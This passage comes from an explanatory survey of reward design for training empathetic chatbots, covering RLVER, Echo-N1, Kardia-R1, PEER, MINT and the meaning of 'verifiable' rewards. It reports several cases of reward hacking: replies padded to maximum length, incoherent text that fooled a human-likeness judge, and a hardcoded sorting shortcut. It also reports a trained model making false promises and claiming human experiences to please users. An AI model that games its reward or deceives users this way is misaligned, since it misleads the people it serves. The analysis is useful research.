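| 3 | Says that hearing others praise him for her work must have been humiliating | +9 | 51 |
| 4 | Advises her to email the manager tomorrow | −5 | 46 |
| 5 | Goes back to her remark that nobody noticed a year of her work | +8 | 54 |
| 6 | Suggests that she shouted because she felt invisible | +10 | 64 |
| 7 | Acknowledges that she is also ashamed of having shouted | +8 | 72 |
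| 8 | Says that shame and justified anger can exist together | +6 | 78 |

The stock comfort in turn 1 drops her score into the low band, so her next message would sound colder. By turn 7 her score has reached the high band and her tone warms. The conversation stops at the turn limit with a reward of 0.78. If PPO's second network had predicted 0.60 for this scenario, the advantage would be 0.18, and training would make all eight replies more likely, including the weak opening and the premature advice.

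The advice in turn 4 might have earned +8 from a character with the same story whose hidden intention was to get practical help, and the next four replies, about her feelings, might have bored her. The policy's task is largely to work out which of these characters it is talking to, and with only eight turns, every wrong guess matters. Turns 1 and 4 together lowered the score by 9 points and used up two chances to gain as many as 20.

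### How much the scores improved

RLVER raised the small model's average score on the 100 test scenarios from 13.3 to as much as 79.2. The table shows the four training runs alongside two commercial models. A conversation counts as a success if it reaches 100 and as a failure if it ends below 10.

| Model | Emotional support score | Successes | Failures | Chit-chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
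| PPO without thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO without thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The gain is far too large to be noise. Using a larger model alone would not have produced it either, since Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family and has about ten times as many parameters, scored only 19.1 when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Wang and colleagues kept 79.2 as their main result when they published the work at ICLR 2026.

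The best trained model and GPT-4o have nearly the same average score, but GPT-4o more often satisfied the user completely. Based on the percentages in the table, the conversations that neither succeeded nor failed must have averaged about 75 for the trained model and about 64 for GPT-4o. RLVER seems to have taught the small model to keep almost every user fairly happy.

The test favoured the 7-billion-parameter model, so the results do not show that it had caught up with GPT-4o. The test scenarios were new to it, but they came from the same kind of prompts as its training scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3 again played the users. The small model had practised thousands of times with such characters, whereas the commercial models received only a short instruction to be emotionally intelligent. Absolute scores also depend on which model plays the user. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3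 with GPT-4o in that role, the average score for a set of chat models rose from 46.5 to 64.8.

The chit-chat test gives a better idea of how far the skill transfers. Its characters want everyday conversation, and some wait for the model to take the lead. Training with PPO and thinking raised the score from 37.8 to 62.1 and cut failures from 58 to 30 per cent. So the policy had learned something useful beyond the emotional support scenarios, but it was still about 19 points behind GPT-4o. The test still uses SAGE's scoring method, so it varies the purpose of the conversation more than the grader's preferences.

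### Thinking and the choice of algorithm

Thinking added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. Part of the PPO gain probably comes from more stable training. Wang and colleagues tracked 30 test cases during training and say the PPO run without thinking collapsed. It ended at 56.7, compared with 79.7 for the run with thinking. They suggest that planning helps the policy explore specific responses, while the model without it settles into phrases such as "I'm here for you". The instruction to be brief may explain some of the difference more simply, and a run with both thinking and the brief style would help separate the two explanations.

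Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO is steadier and that PPO can reach higher scores, but the evidence for the second claim is mixed. PPO with thinking leads by 79.2 to 72.0 on the full test, but GRPO with thinking reached 83.8 on the 30 tracked cases, the highest score of any run, and they elsewhere report its benchmark score as 77.7. The difference in successes, 42 against 34 in 100 conversations, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the conversations are treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Choosing between the algorithms would take several runs of each.

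Training on the emotion score did little damage to other abilities. For PPO with thinking, accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 fell from 77.8 to 76.6 per cent. The score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 26.7 to 28.0, while the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a minimum word count, fell from 70.4 to 68.6. The largest loss in any of the four runs was 2.6 points in mathematics, for GRPO with thinking. These tests cover skills unrelated to comforting people, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at telling upset users something unwelcome.

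### What the trained models learned to say

To see how the replies changed, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the support strategies in each one, then calculated the average change in the emotion score after replies that used each strategy. Early in training, almost every strategy lowered the score, even expressions of empathy. The sympathy the untrained model offered tended to annoy the user, so its problem was not simply that it offered too little.

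Praise and deep empathy became much more common during training. The frequency measure for deep empathy, which includes inferring what the user has left unsaid, rose from 0.8 to 6.53 in the PPO run with thinking, but reached only 2.1 without thinking. With thinking, the effect of deep empathy also became positive, at about 4 points per use. Advice remained rare in every run, but its average effect in the PPO run with thinking went from −4.0 to above zero. This suggests that the policy became better at choosing when to advise, although the effect varied a lot during training.

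Wang and colleagues read the pattern as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and argue that the reward stopped the policy from using advice as a shortcut. The pattern may be due as much to the simulated users as to the policy. Every training character had the stated goal of gaining emotional satisfaction by talking, and the screenwriter's instructions put the hidden intention ahead of seeking specific advice. A policy could therefore do well by offering warmth to all the characters and solutions to only a few, even though half of them wanted advice, analysis or help with reflection.

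The two PPO models differed when a judge graded five broader abilities from 1 to 5. The model with thinking scored 3.56 for depth of empathy and 3.44 for insight into the user's central problem, while the one without thinking did best at offering workable solutions, at 3.77. Sample conversations illustrate this with the same character, an employee whose idea was rejected in a meeting and who secretly wants sincere praise and a sign that someone is determined to help. The thinking model first talks about the hurt of being cut off in public. When the employee admits to lacking confidence, it recognises the wish for encouragement and praises the courage it took to speak.

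The other model proposes to rework the idea in a document and go over it that night. It also says "We can grab a bite later too if you want" and later promises to be there clapping at the next presentation, neither of which it can do. The template encourages this kind of talk by casting the policy as a friend. The simulated user has no reason to object, because its conversation ends within a few turns, before any of these promises could be broken. The reward therefore does nothing to discourage false promises that the character enjoys hearing. A real user would notice them at once or, worse, might half believe them.

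### Training with a stricter user

If lenient simulated users let a policy succeed with general warmth, more demanding ones might teach it to find out what each person needs. Wang and colleagues tested this with a stricter simulated user. The ordinary version may respond well to encouragement that has little to do with its hidden intention, but the stricter version's mood improves only when a reply addresses that intention. The stricter version is also firmly instructed not to reveal the intention, and it mentions more details from its persona and background to compensate.

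Both versions of the simulated user received the same conversations and the same final replies. The ordinary user's emotion score rose after 52.4 per cent of the replies, and the stricter user's after 33.1 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 also compared each user's thoughts with its messages to rate how fully the user expressed its emotions and needs. The ordinary version scored 78.6 per cent and the stricter one 63.6 per cent.

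The researchers then trained new models with the stricter user, using PPO, and tested all the models with both versions.

| Trained with | Thinking | Score with ordinary users | Score with stricter users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary users | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Stricter users | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Stricter users | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Training with stricter users produced worse models on both tests. The model without thinking barely improved on its starting score of 13.3. The results in the last column are more surprising, because a model trained with stricter users scored lower with those users than a model that had never been trained with them. This rules out the explanation that strict training had simply specialised the models for strict users at the expense of easier ones.

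Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users give too little feedback while the policy is still exploring. A weak model seldom finds a reply that such a user likes, so it has few successes to learn from. As a simplified example, suppose that every accepted reply adds 10 points, every rejected one subtracts 10, and acceptance is independent from turn to turn. The chance that a user who starts at 40 leaves after four rejections in a row is then about 5 per cent at the ordinary acceptance rate and 20 per cent at the stricter one. The untrained model's replies were probably worse than those used to measure these rates, so its conversations would have ended early even more often.

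Other results fit this account. The thinking model, which could reason about unstated needs, still improved under strict training, mainly in insight and depth of empathy. Its ability to offer solutions declined. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to conversations that seldom reached the point where a solution would have been welcome.

The explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiment changed several things at once. The stricter user was harder to please and less open about its needs, and either change could have caused the trouble. A user who is hard to please but says plainly what is wrong might train a model very well. The underlying language model may also have differed. Wang and colleagues say they chose a particular release of DeepSeek-V3 for the stricter user because it would follow instructions more closely, which implies a change. Elsewhere, however, they list the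 same release for simulated users in general. PPO without thinking had also been unstable even with ordinary users, so its score of 19.8 might partly reflect an unlucky run.

The reward could also be responsible for the weak signal. A conversation whose emotion score climbs to 60 before the policy ruins it earns almost the same reward as one that fails from the start. Rewarding the change after each turn, as MICA does, would still credit the early replies that worked. If strict training succeeded with that reward, the cause would be how RLVER converts the user's reactions into a reward, rather than the user's reserve.

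Changing the order of training would test the researchers' explanation more directly. Developers could train a policy with ordinary users until it rarely failed, then switch to stricter ones. If early failure was the obstacle, the policy should keep improving after the switch and score above 59.6 on the stricter test. There is room to improve, since even the best model scored almost 20 points lower with users who wanted their particular need addressed. Some of that drop is unavoidable because stricter users give lower scores to the same replies. The rest may be the part of the 79.2 that came from encouragement that would have pleased almost any ordinary user.

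## Using a judge's verdict on the reply as the reward

RLVER rewards its policy only after a whole conversation with a simulated user. A judge can grade a single reply to an existing conversation, which takes less compute and lets developers specify what they want instead of relying on a simulated user's preferences. But a policy trained against a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as meet its standards, so developers have tried several forms of verdict that might make this harder.

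### Turning a verdict into a number

A judge can score a reply on its own or compare it with another reply. Reward models trained on preference pairs suit comparison better, because their training fixes only the gap between two scores:

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Developers can get the second score by choosing a reference reply for each conversation, then reward the policy when its own reply scores higher. This sets a definite target and weakens the incentive to produce replies with extreme scores.

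The comparison can produce a probability or a yes or no. Suppose a reward model overvalues length and scores four equally good replies to the angry employee 1, 3, 5 and 9, from shortest to longest. It scores the reference 2. The table shows the advantage GRPO would calculate for each reply under three kinds of reward.

| Reply | Score | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage from the score | Advantage from the probability | Advantage from yes or no |
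|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.27 | −1.18 | −1.62 | −1.73 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.73 | −0.51 | −0.02 | +0.58 |
| Long | 5 | 0.95 | +0.17 | +0.74 | +0.58 |
| Very long | 9 | 0.999 | +1.52 | +0.90 | +0.58 |

With the raw score, training pushes mainly towards the longest reply. With the probability, it encourages the two longest replies about equally, and with the yes/no reward it encourages all three replies that beat the reference equally. The bias remains, because the short reply still loses under all three rewards. But once every reply in a group beats the reference, the yes/no rewards are equal and the push towards length stops. The probabilities would still differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the difference.

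Developers also choose between a scalar model and a generative one. Having the judge write out its reasons should make its verdict depend more on what this particular user needs and less on surface features such as length. Liu and colleagues report that generative reward models often do better than scalar ones built on the same language model, especially at picking the best of several answers, but are usually slower. Their evidence comes from reasoning tasks such as mathematics, where a written check can expose a definite error.

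Finally, the judge can give one overall grade or follow a rubric with separate grades for qualities such as empathy, relevance and safety. Separate grades make it harder for a good general impression to hide a particular fault, but adding them up partly undoes this. For example, a warm, fluent and relevant reply that advised the employee to delete her colleague's files could fail on safety and still earn a high total.

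### A reply that has to beat a reference

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) combined a reference reply, written reasoning and a yes/no reward. They work at NatureSelect, a start-up that develops AI companions, so they had a commercial interest in a model that people enjoy talking to. They trained their policy from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues built the judge's training data by critique and rewriting. A language model picked out conversations that called for empathy from a collection produced by human annotators. In the critique step, Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred each user's personality, situation, preferences and sensitivities, then wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5 with reasons. The annotator who had labelled the conversation checked the results. In the rewriting step, the model improved replies graded 3 or below until it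 arrived at a "golden" version. Higher-graded replies were not rewritten because Gemini tended to make better ones worse. Each training example paired a golden reply with a lower-scoring one.

They had Gemini infer the user's preferences because they expected annotators to favour their own. An affectionate reply that pleases an expressive user may feel intrusive to a guarded one. Using Gemini doesn't remove personal taste from the data, though, since its inferences about what a guarded user wants may also be wrong. The annotators' check is the main protection against such errors.

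For training the policy, the reward was

empathy reward = 1 if the judge ranks the policy's reply above the reference, otherwise 0.

The references were Gemini replies with a grade of 3, which the judge's instructions define as the right approach with clear flaws. With near-perfect references, the policy would have received only zeros in many groups and learned nothing from them. The researchers also dropped conversations in which the policy already reliably beat the reference, because consistent wins would have left it nothing to learn from either.

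In one sample verdict, the judge scores two replies to a student who says that all the memorising for an entrance exam is breaking them down. The first reply sympathises and asks whether they are still memorising. The second says that just hearing about it "gives me a headache", calls the work torture and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge writes a profile of the student and decides that they want someone to recognise the pain of memorising. It gives the first reply 3 points, because the question leads back to the task, and the second 5. Its instructions describe a 5 as "almost impossible to achieve", so the judge seems to score more generously than its rubric allows. Such generosity distorts a comparison with a reference reply less than it distorts an absolute score, provided that the judge is equally generous to both replies.

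### Multiplying rewards when training the judge

The judge itself learned by reinforcement learning. It read two replies, wrote its reasoning and chose one, and its reward was

process score × verdict,

where the verdict counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The process score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many of the important reasoning steps the judge covered and whether it followed the required format.

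Multiplying the two scores can push training in a different direction from adding them. In the invented example below, a judge makes four attempts at a hard case and gets only one right. The table compares the product of the two scores with their average, and shows in brackets how far each reward is from the group's mean.

| Attempt | Process score | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, thin reasoning | 0.4 | 0.70 (+0.35) | 0.40 (+0.30) |
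| Wrong, polished reasoning | 0.9 | 0.45 (+0.10) | 0 (−0.10) |
| Wrong, weak reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.10) |
| Wrong, very weak reasoning | 0.2 | 0.10 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.10) |

If the reward is the average, the polished wrong answer scores above the mean, so training makes it more likely. The product makes every wrong answer less likely, however well written. It also discourages guessing. A judge choosing between two replies will be right about half the time by luck, but a lucky guess with a process score of 0.1 gets a reward of only 0.1. The disadvantage is that a group with no correct verdict gives no signal, even if the reasoning in one attempt was much better than in the others.

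Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with one that counted only the verdict. The verdict-only version soon reached its highest training reward and then got worse on held-out cases, while the full version kept improving. This is good evidence for including a process score. It doesn't show that multiplying works better than adding, because they did not train a judge on the sum.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter judge and used it to generate a large amount of reasoning. They kept only the sound examples, with some human review, and began training a 32-billion-parameter judge on them. Prompting Gemini to judge instead would have required instructions thousands of tokens long, because its performance collapsed when they were shortened. Sending that much text for every reply in a training run would have been too slow and expensive.

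### Rewarding replies that sound human

A second judge graded style:

human-likeness reward = 1 if the judge considers a human author more likely than a machine, otherwise 0.

The two rewards were added together, except in casual conversations, which had no reference reply and used only the human-likeness reward. When both applied, a reply that sounded human but lost to the reference earned the same total as an empathetic reply that sounded like a machine.

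General models were poor at spotting human-written text. When Zhang and colleagues used one as the judge, the rewards it gave kept rising while the policy's writing became stranger. They saved machine-written text that had fooled a judge as a test set of "hard negatives". One example degenerates into "you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the passage as human-written with 95 per cent confidence, taking the repetition as a sign that the writer was overcome by emotion.

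They then trained two judges of their own, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the conversation. To teach the second judge to check whether a reply made sense in context, they replaced the last reply in human conversations with a machine-written one and swapped the final user messages between conversations.

| Judge | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
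| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge without context | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge with context | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge without context caused severe reward hacking, although it looks like the obvious choice. The policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that did not follow logically from the conversation, which the judge could not detect without seeing that conversation. The judge with context missed more than two-thirds of the hard negatives but was the only one usable for training. The hard negatives came from a policy that had exploited a different judge, so they are a poor guide to the weaknesses a new policy will find in a new judge. It is less clear why the low score of the judge with context did no visible harm. Perhaps the policy never produced text like the hard negatives, or the empathy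 judge marked it down.

Rewarding a model for passing as human also encourages it to make claims that only a human can truthfully make. The headache in the exam example is a mild case, and even the empathy judge gave that reply full marks.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Zhang and colleagues' most useful comparison is between their own judge and WorldPM-72B, a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the same preference pairs. They tested the judges on held-out pairs from the same annotators and on pairs with replies written by another model, Kimi-K2.

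| Judge | Type | Held-out pairs | Pairs with Kimi-K2 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B | Scalar | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Echo-N1 judge, 32B | Generative | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Echo-N1 judge, 8B | Generative | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The generative judges were scored more strictly. They read both replies together and can favour whichever comes first, so they earned a point only if they chose correctly in both orders. A judge that is right in both orders 69.0 per cent of the time has an average single-order accuracy between 69.0 and 84.5 per cent, so the scoring rule could explain WorldPM's lead on the Kimi-K2 pairs. On the held-out pairs, the 32B judge's single-order accuracy is at most 96.7 per cent, so WorldPM was slightly more accurate there.

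Training with WorldPM as the reward, however, drove the policy's replies to the maximum length within a few steps, with both GRPO and DAPO, a related algorithm. The better replies in the preference data were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to favour length regardless of content. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source cannot reveal this bias, because the longer reply is usually the better one there too. Liu and colleagues also caution that a reward model's accuracy on such tests may not predict how well it works in reinforcement learning.

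With the generative judge, rewards grew steadily and replies didn't suddenly lengthen. But the comparison changed several things at once, since the generative judge reasoned first, compared each reply with a reference and gave a yes/no verdict. Zhang and colleagues also say the stable run included the human-likeness judge, which may itself have discouraged padding.

Their further runs with WorldPM tested two of these factors separately. Reward hacking began at around 3,000 training samples without a reference and around 4,000 with one. It also began later with yes/no rewards than with probabilities. This fits the worked example above, in which both choices weaken the incentive to write longer replies but don't remove it. These runs used high-scoring replies as references, while Echo-N1 was trained against flawed replies that are easier to beat, so the delay might have been different with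 those. The results support using a reference and a yes/no verdict, but a developer with a biased judge would still have to fix the judge or stop training early.

### How good Echo-N1 became

Gemini 2.5 Pro compared replies in emotional conversations. It preferred Echo-N1 to the original Qwen3-32B in 79.9 per cent of cases, to Doubao 1.5 Character (a commercial role-playing model) in 95.5 per cent, and to Kimi-K2 in only 38.0 per cent. In a second test, the models talked to simulated users in 30 difficult scenarios, with one model playing the user and another doing the scoring. Zhang and colleagues think SAGE does not separate these roles. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 scenarios, Doubao in 4 and the original Qwen model in none.

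The work used Gemini at almost every stage. Gemini wrote the golden replies and the references, judged the first test and scored the second, in which it also ranked first overall. A panel of four language models, including Gemini, agreed with the broad ranking. The paper's conclusion lists human evaluation among its methods, but the results contain no human ratings of Echo-N1. The improvement over the original model is probably real, since it is large and several judges agree on it, but it is not known whether users would feel better after talking to Echo-N1.

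The second test, which tracks progress on cognitive, affective and proactive needs, also showed an unexpected weakness. Echo-N1 made clear progress on the cognitive needs but often failed to meet the affective ones. It tended to analyse the problem and offer a new perspective before the user felt accepted. The judge's instructions may be partly responsible, because their first principle is that a reply must recognise the user's viewpoint and efforts, and they discourage replies that only soothe the user's feelings. Echo-N1 also did worse than the original model on a private test of skills such as remembering earlier messages and keeping track of who said what. The score fell from 45.5 to 29.1 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 34.6 after reinforcement learning.

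### Adding up a rubric

Yuan and colleagues gave Kardia-R1 a broader reward than a single comparison:

reward = (format + emotion + rubric) ÷ 3.

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The format score falls with each departure from the model's fixed sequence of steps. The emotion score is 1 if the policy names the labelled emotion, one of 32, and 0 otherwise. For the rubric score, an 8-billion-parameter judge grades relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the persona, and safety.

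These weights favour the emotion label over the rubric. If the rubric grades run from 1 to 5 and count equally, raising empathy by one point adds about 0.017 to the reward, while naming the right emotion adds 0.333, or 20 times as much. The rubric has the most influence when all the attempts in a group name the same emotion in the correct format, because its grades alone then determine the ranking.

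The training conversations came from KardiaBench, a collection of about 22,000 dialogues. Yuan and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o, combining situations from EmpatheticDialogues with 671 anonymised profiles from an online personality forum. The policy first learned by imitation from the easier conversations, then by GRPO from the harder ones. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model show what each stage contributed. GPT-5-mini graded the last three columns.

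| Version | Correct emotion | Empathy | Persona | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5% | 2.59 | 3.75 | 4.49 |
| After imitation | 66.4% | 3.74 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| After imitation and rubric reward | 66.5% | 3.79 | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| After imitation and a scalar reward model | 44.9% | 3.10 | 4.12 | 4.51 |

Imitation produced almost all the gains in emotion recognition and empathy. The rubric reward added a modest improvement, mostly in fitting the reply to the user's profile. On the smallest model, Gemma-2B, it slightly lowered relevance and safety. The rubric's clearest advantage was over the scalar reward model, which undid much of what the policy had learned. But that reward model was general-purpose and may have been poor at judging empathy, so the comparison doesn't show that rubrics are better than scalar reward models in general.

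Three psychology experts also compared Kardia-R1 with GPT-4o and with PsyLLM, a specialised counselling model, in 160 test cases. They preferred Kardia-R1, particularly for empathy and relevance. When the experts could not agree, a language model decided. The experts did not compare Kardia-R1 with the version trained only by imitation, so the rubric reward may explain little of their preference.

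### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the reply

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, gave more of the reward to the reasoning before the reply. They are a university group separate from RLVER's. Their policy analyses the conversation so far, infers the user's emotional state from the text and sometimes a photograph of the user's face, and chooses a support strategy. Only then does it write the reply. The reward has a maximum of 3 points:

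The reward is the sum of 0.5 for each of the three steps the judge marks correct, 0.5 if the reply matches or beats a reference, and 1 if nothing is missing.

The reasoning can therefore add three times as much to the reward as the reply. If separate models graded the two, their grades could conflict. For instance, one model could approve a plan to comfort the employee while the other gave top marks to a reply full of practical advice. PEER uses one generative reward model, which grades the steps in order and then judges the reply in light of them.

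This model was trained on labels from 20 annotators, who marked reasoning steps as correct or incorrect and picked the better of two replies. They produced 21,868 annotations across 5,467 dialogues. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for the steps and 0.56 for the replies. Kardia-R1's rubric judge had no such human judgements of quality.

The resulting judge was better than general models but still made many mistakes. When comparing a pair of replies, it chose the correct verdict out of four 62 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-4o. It detected 67 per cent of the incorrect analyses of the conversation, 43 per cent of the incorrect strategies and 30 per cent of the incorrect emotional inferences. A policy that misread the user's feelings would therefore usually still receive the half point.

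### Paying for variety

During training, the PEER policy began to repeat itself. Wang and colleagues responded by dividing the reward:

adjusted reward = reward ÷ [(1 + τ × similarity to the conversation) × (1 + τ × similarity to the other attempts)].

The factor τ is close to 0 for replies of only a few words, so greetings are not penalized, and close to 1 for replies of 20 words. A long reply that earned 2.5 points, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.6, would keep 1.12. Halving both similarities would raise that to 1.60, and the difference of 0.48 is almost as much as the policy gains by beating the reference.

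On SAGE, the adjustment made a considerable difference.

| Version | SAGE score | Failures | Diversity on ESC-Eval | Safety on ESC-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5 | 16.5% | 77.4 | 98.8 |
| After imitation | 26.0 | 47.5% | 62.6 | 87.5 |
| With the judged reward | 73.5 | 13.5% | 67.9 | 96.3 |
| With the judged reward and repetition penalty | 85.1 | 4.5% | 78.5 | 91.6 |

Imitation badly damaged a model that was already good at this test, and the judged reward only brought it back to where it had started. The improvement over the original came with the repetition penalty. This gain is more convincing than a similar one would be in RLVER, because PEER had not trained with SAGE's simulated users. Safety fell from 96.3 to 91.6 on ESC-Eval, a benchmark graded by language models, which is a concern because rewarding unusual replies may also reward less careful ones. Three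 annotators compared PEER with GPT-4o and two open models on 200 cases, and Wang and colleagues describe its performance as competitive. This comparison did not include the earlier versions of PEER.

Text similarity is a crude measure of repetition, because a model can repeat a tactic in new words. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the tactics themselves, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. Human supporters reused a tactic in their next reply 27 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 and two other older chat models did so 50 to 56 per cent of the time. Users were somewhat less willing to return to conversations with more repetition, but the correlation was weak (−0.29).

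Their method, MINT, uses the reward

quality + KL(tactics in this reply ‖ tactics in the previous reply).

A scalar reward model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies supplies the quality score. A second model labels each sentence with any of ten tactics. The KL term, a measure also used to keep a policy near its starting model, scores novelty by how much the mix of tactics has changed since the previous reply. If the previous reply to the employee contained two sentences of advice, two more would score 0, one sentence of advice and one question would score about 0.64, and two questions would score about 2.03. The program then rescales quality and novelty so that the lowest value in each group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A length penalty applies above 200 tokens.

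Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 322 real conversations between users and chat models. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Empathy, 1 to 5 | Tactics repeated in the next reply | Tactics per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.75 | 57% | 4.7 |
| Quality | 4.62 | 67% | 6.6 |
| Quality and novelty | 4.67 | 42% | 4.7 |
| Quality and variety within a reply | 3.49 | 86% | 8.8 |

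The quality reward alone produced nearly all the improvement in empathy but increased repetition. Adding the novelty term reversed that increase without reducing empathy, though on the smaller model repetition only returned to its original 51 per cent. Telling the untrained 4-billion-parameter model which tactics it had already used reduced repetition to 40 per cent, slightly below the trained model's rate, but the untrained model's empathy score stayed at 3.78.

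The last row is a clear case of reward hacking. The extra reward for using many tactics in one reply led the model to use almost all of them every time, including talking about itself. Its self-orientation score rose from 1.08 to 4.23 on a scale of 1 to 5. This reward made the model much worse, although rewarding variety from one reply to the next improved it.

A language model graded empathy in these tests. Its grades agreed moderately well with those of human experts on existing conversations, but no people rated MINT's replies. The judge gave the human supporters in the test set 2.90, lower than the untrained model's score. The supporters' replies averaged 21 words, compared with about 170 for MINT's, so the scale may favour longer replies that have room to validate, explore and explain.

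### The designs compared

| System | What earns the reward | Protection against exploitation | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo-N1 | 1 for beating a reference, plus 1 for sounding human | Written reasoning, reference reply, yes/no verdicts | None reported |
| Kardia-R1 | Average of format, emotion label and five-part rubric | Separate criteria and a fixed label | Three experts, 160 cases |
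| PEER | Up to 3 points for reasoning, reply and format | Reference reply, joint grading, repetition penalty | Three annotators, 200 cases |
| MINT | Quality score plus change of tactics | Novelty term and length penalty | None of its replies |

All four policies learn by writing a single reply to an existing conversation. If the policy asks the employee what hurt most, she never answers during training, so the judge has to estimate the question's value without her answer. A question that would have led her to admit she was ashamed of shouting can therefore score lower than a polished sentence of sympathy. Zhang and colleagues call their setup "pseudo multi-turn" and plan to replace it with live conversations, in which the judge could see the user's response.

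## What makes a reward verifiable

Empathy has no answer key, so developers can compare a judge's verdict on an empathetic reply only with other opinions. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call RLVER's emotion score a verifiable reward. They took the term from mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right and developers expect the reward to be hard to exploit. Whether the term also fits a simulated user's mood depends on which features of those checks matter.

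### The standard cases and the origin of the term

In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from the model's solution and compares it with the known answer. In programming, it runs the model's code on test inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. A program can also check whether the model followed certain kinds of instructions. The IFEval test covers 25 of them, including a minimum length and a keyword that has to appear a certain number of times.

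Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They kept the standard objective for training on human preferences, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a rule:

reward = 10 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0.

The training set contained 14,973 mathematics problems and the same number of prompts with checkable instructions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, and the IFEval score from 81.1 to 82.4. The average over all the benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, so the method mainly improved the skills it rewarded.

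The idea of verifiable rewards is older than the name. Lambert describes updating a model on whether its answer is correct as "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". The RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* treats the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as the catalyst for the method's wide adoption. According to Web Directions' *The RLVR Revolution*, a summary of an interview with Lambert, the name first considered was "RL from Ground Truths", which seemed less general. The broader name fits rewards for meeting a word limit, which has no single true answer, and makes the term easier to apply where no ground truth exists at all.

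Definitions have varied since then. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) requires rewards to be "deterministic, programmatically checkable", while *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls for "automatically checkable" signals in place of models of human preference. A simulated user's score fails the first, stricter definition but might meet the second if a language model's verdict counts as a check.

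### Five properties behind one word

A good mathematics checker has five properties that need not occur together:

- Its output is repeatable, meaning that the same reply always gets the same score.
- Its procedure is inspectable, so an outsider can follow every step from the reply to the score.
- Something other than the grader's opinion fixes the correct answer.
- Its error is low, meaning that its verdicts usually match that answer.
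- It resists optimisation, so higher scores still mean better replies after a policy has trained on them.

A checker can be repeatable and still be wrong. If its answer key misprints 42 as 24, it will reject every correct solution to that problem.

Proving which model produced a score doesn't make the score correct. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a marketplace that pays workers according to a reward model's scores. There, "verifiable" means that the provider can prove it ran the registered model on the right request. The proof would expose a provider that substituted a cheaper model. But if the registered model overrates long replies, the proof confirms only that this model produced the inflated score.

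A test with low measured error can still fail under optimisation, because developers measure error on a particular set of answers and training changes the answers. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and the only test is whether 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. Nearly every honest attempt that passes will be a real sorting function, so the test looks accurate. A program that returns 1, 2, 3 for any input also passes and earns the same reward. If that shortcut is easier to learn, the policy may end up using it every time, and every solution the test accepts will then be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that in simulations of such training, acceptance rose while correctness eventually fell.

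Even a perfectly accurate check can reward the wrong thing. A program can count words exactly, but a policy can reach 400 words with filler. Lambert and colleagues saw over-optimisation on their instruction prompts, and models that moved further from their starting point typically had lower average scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal".

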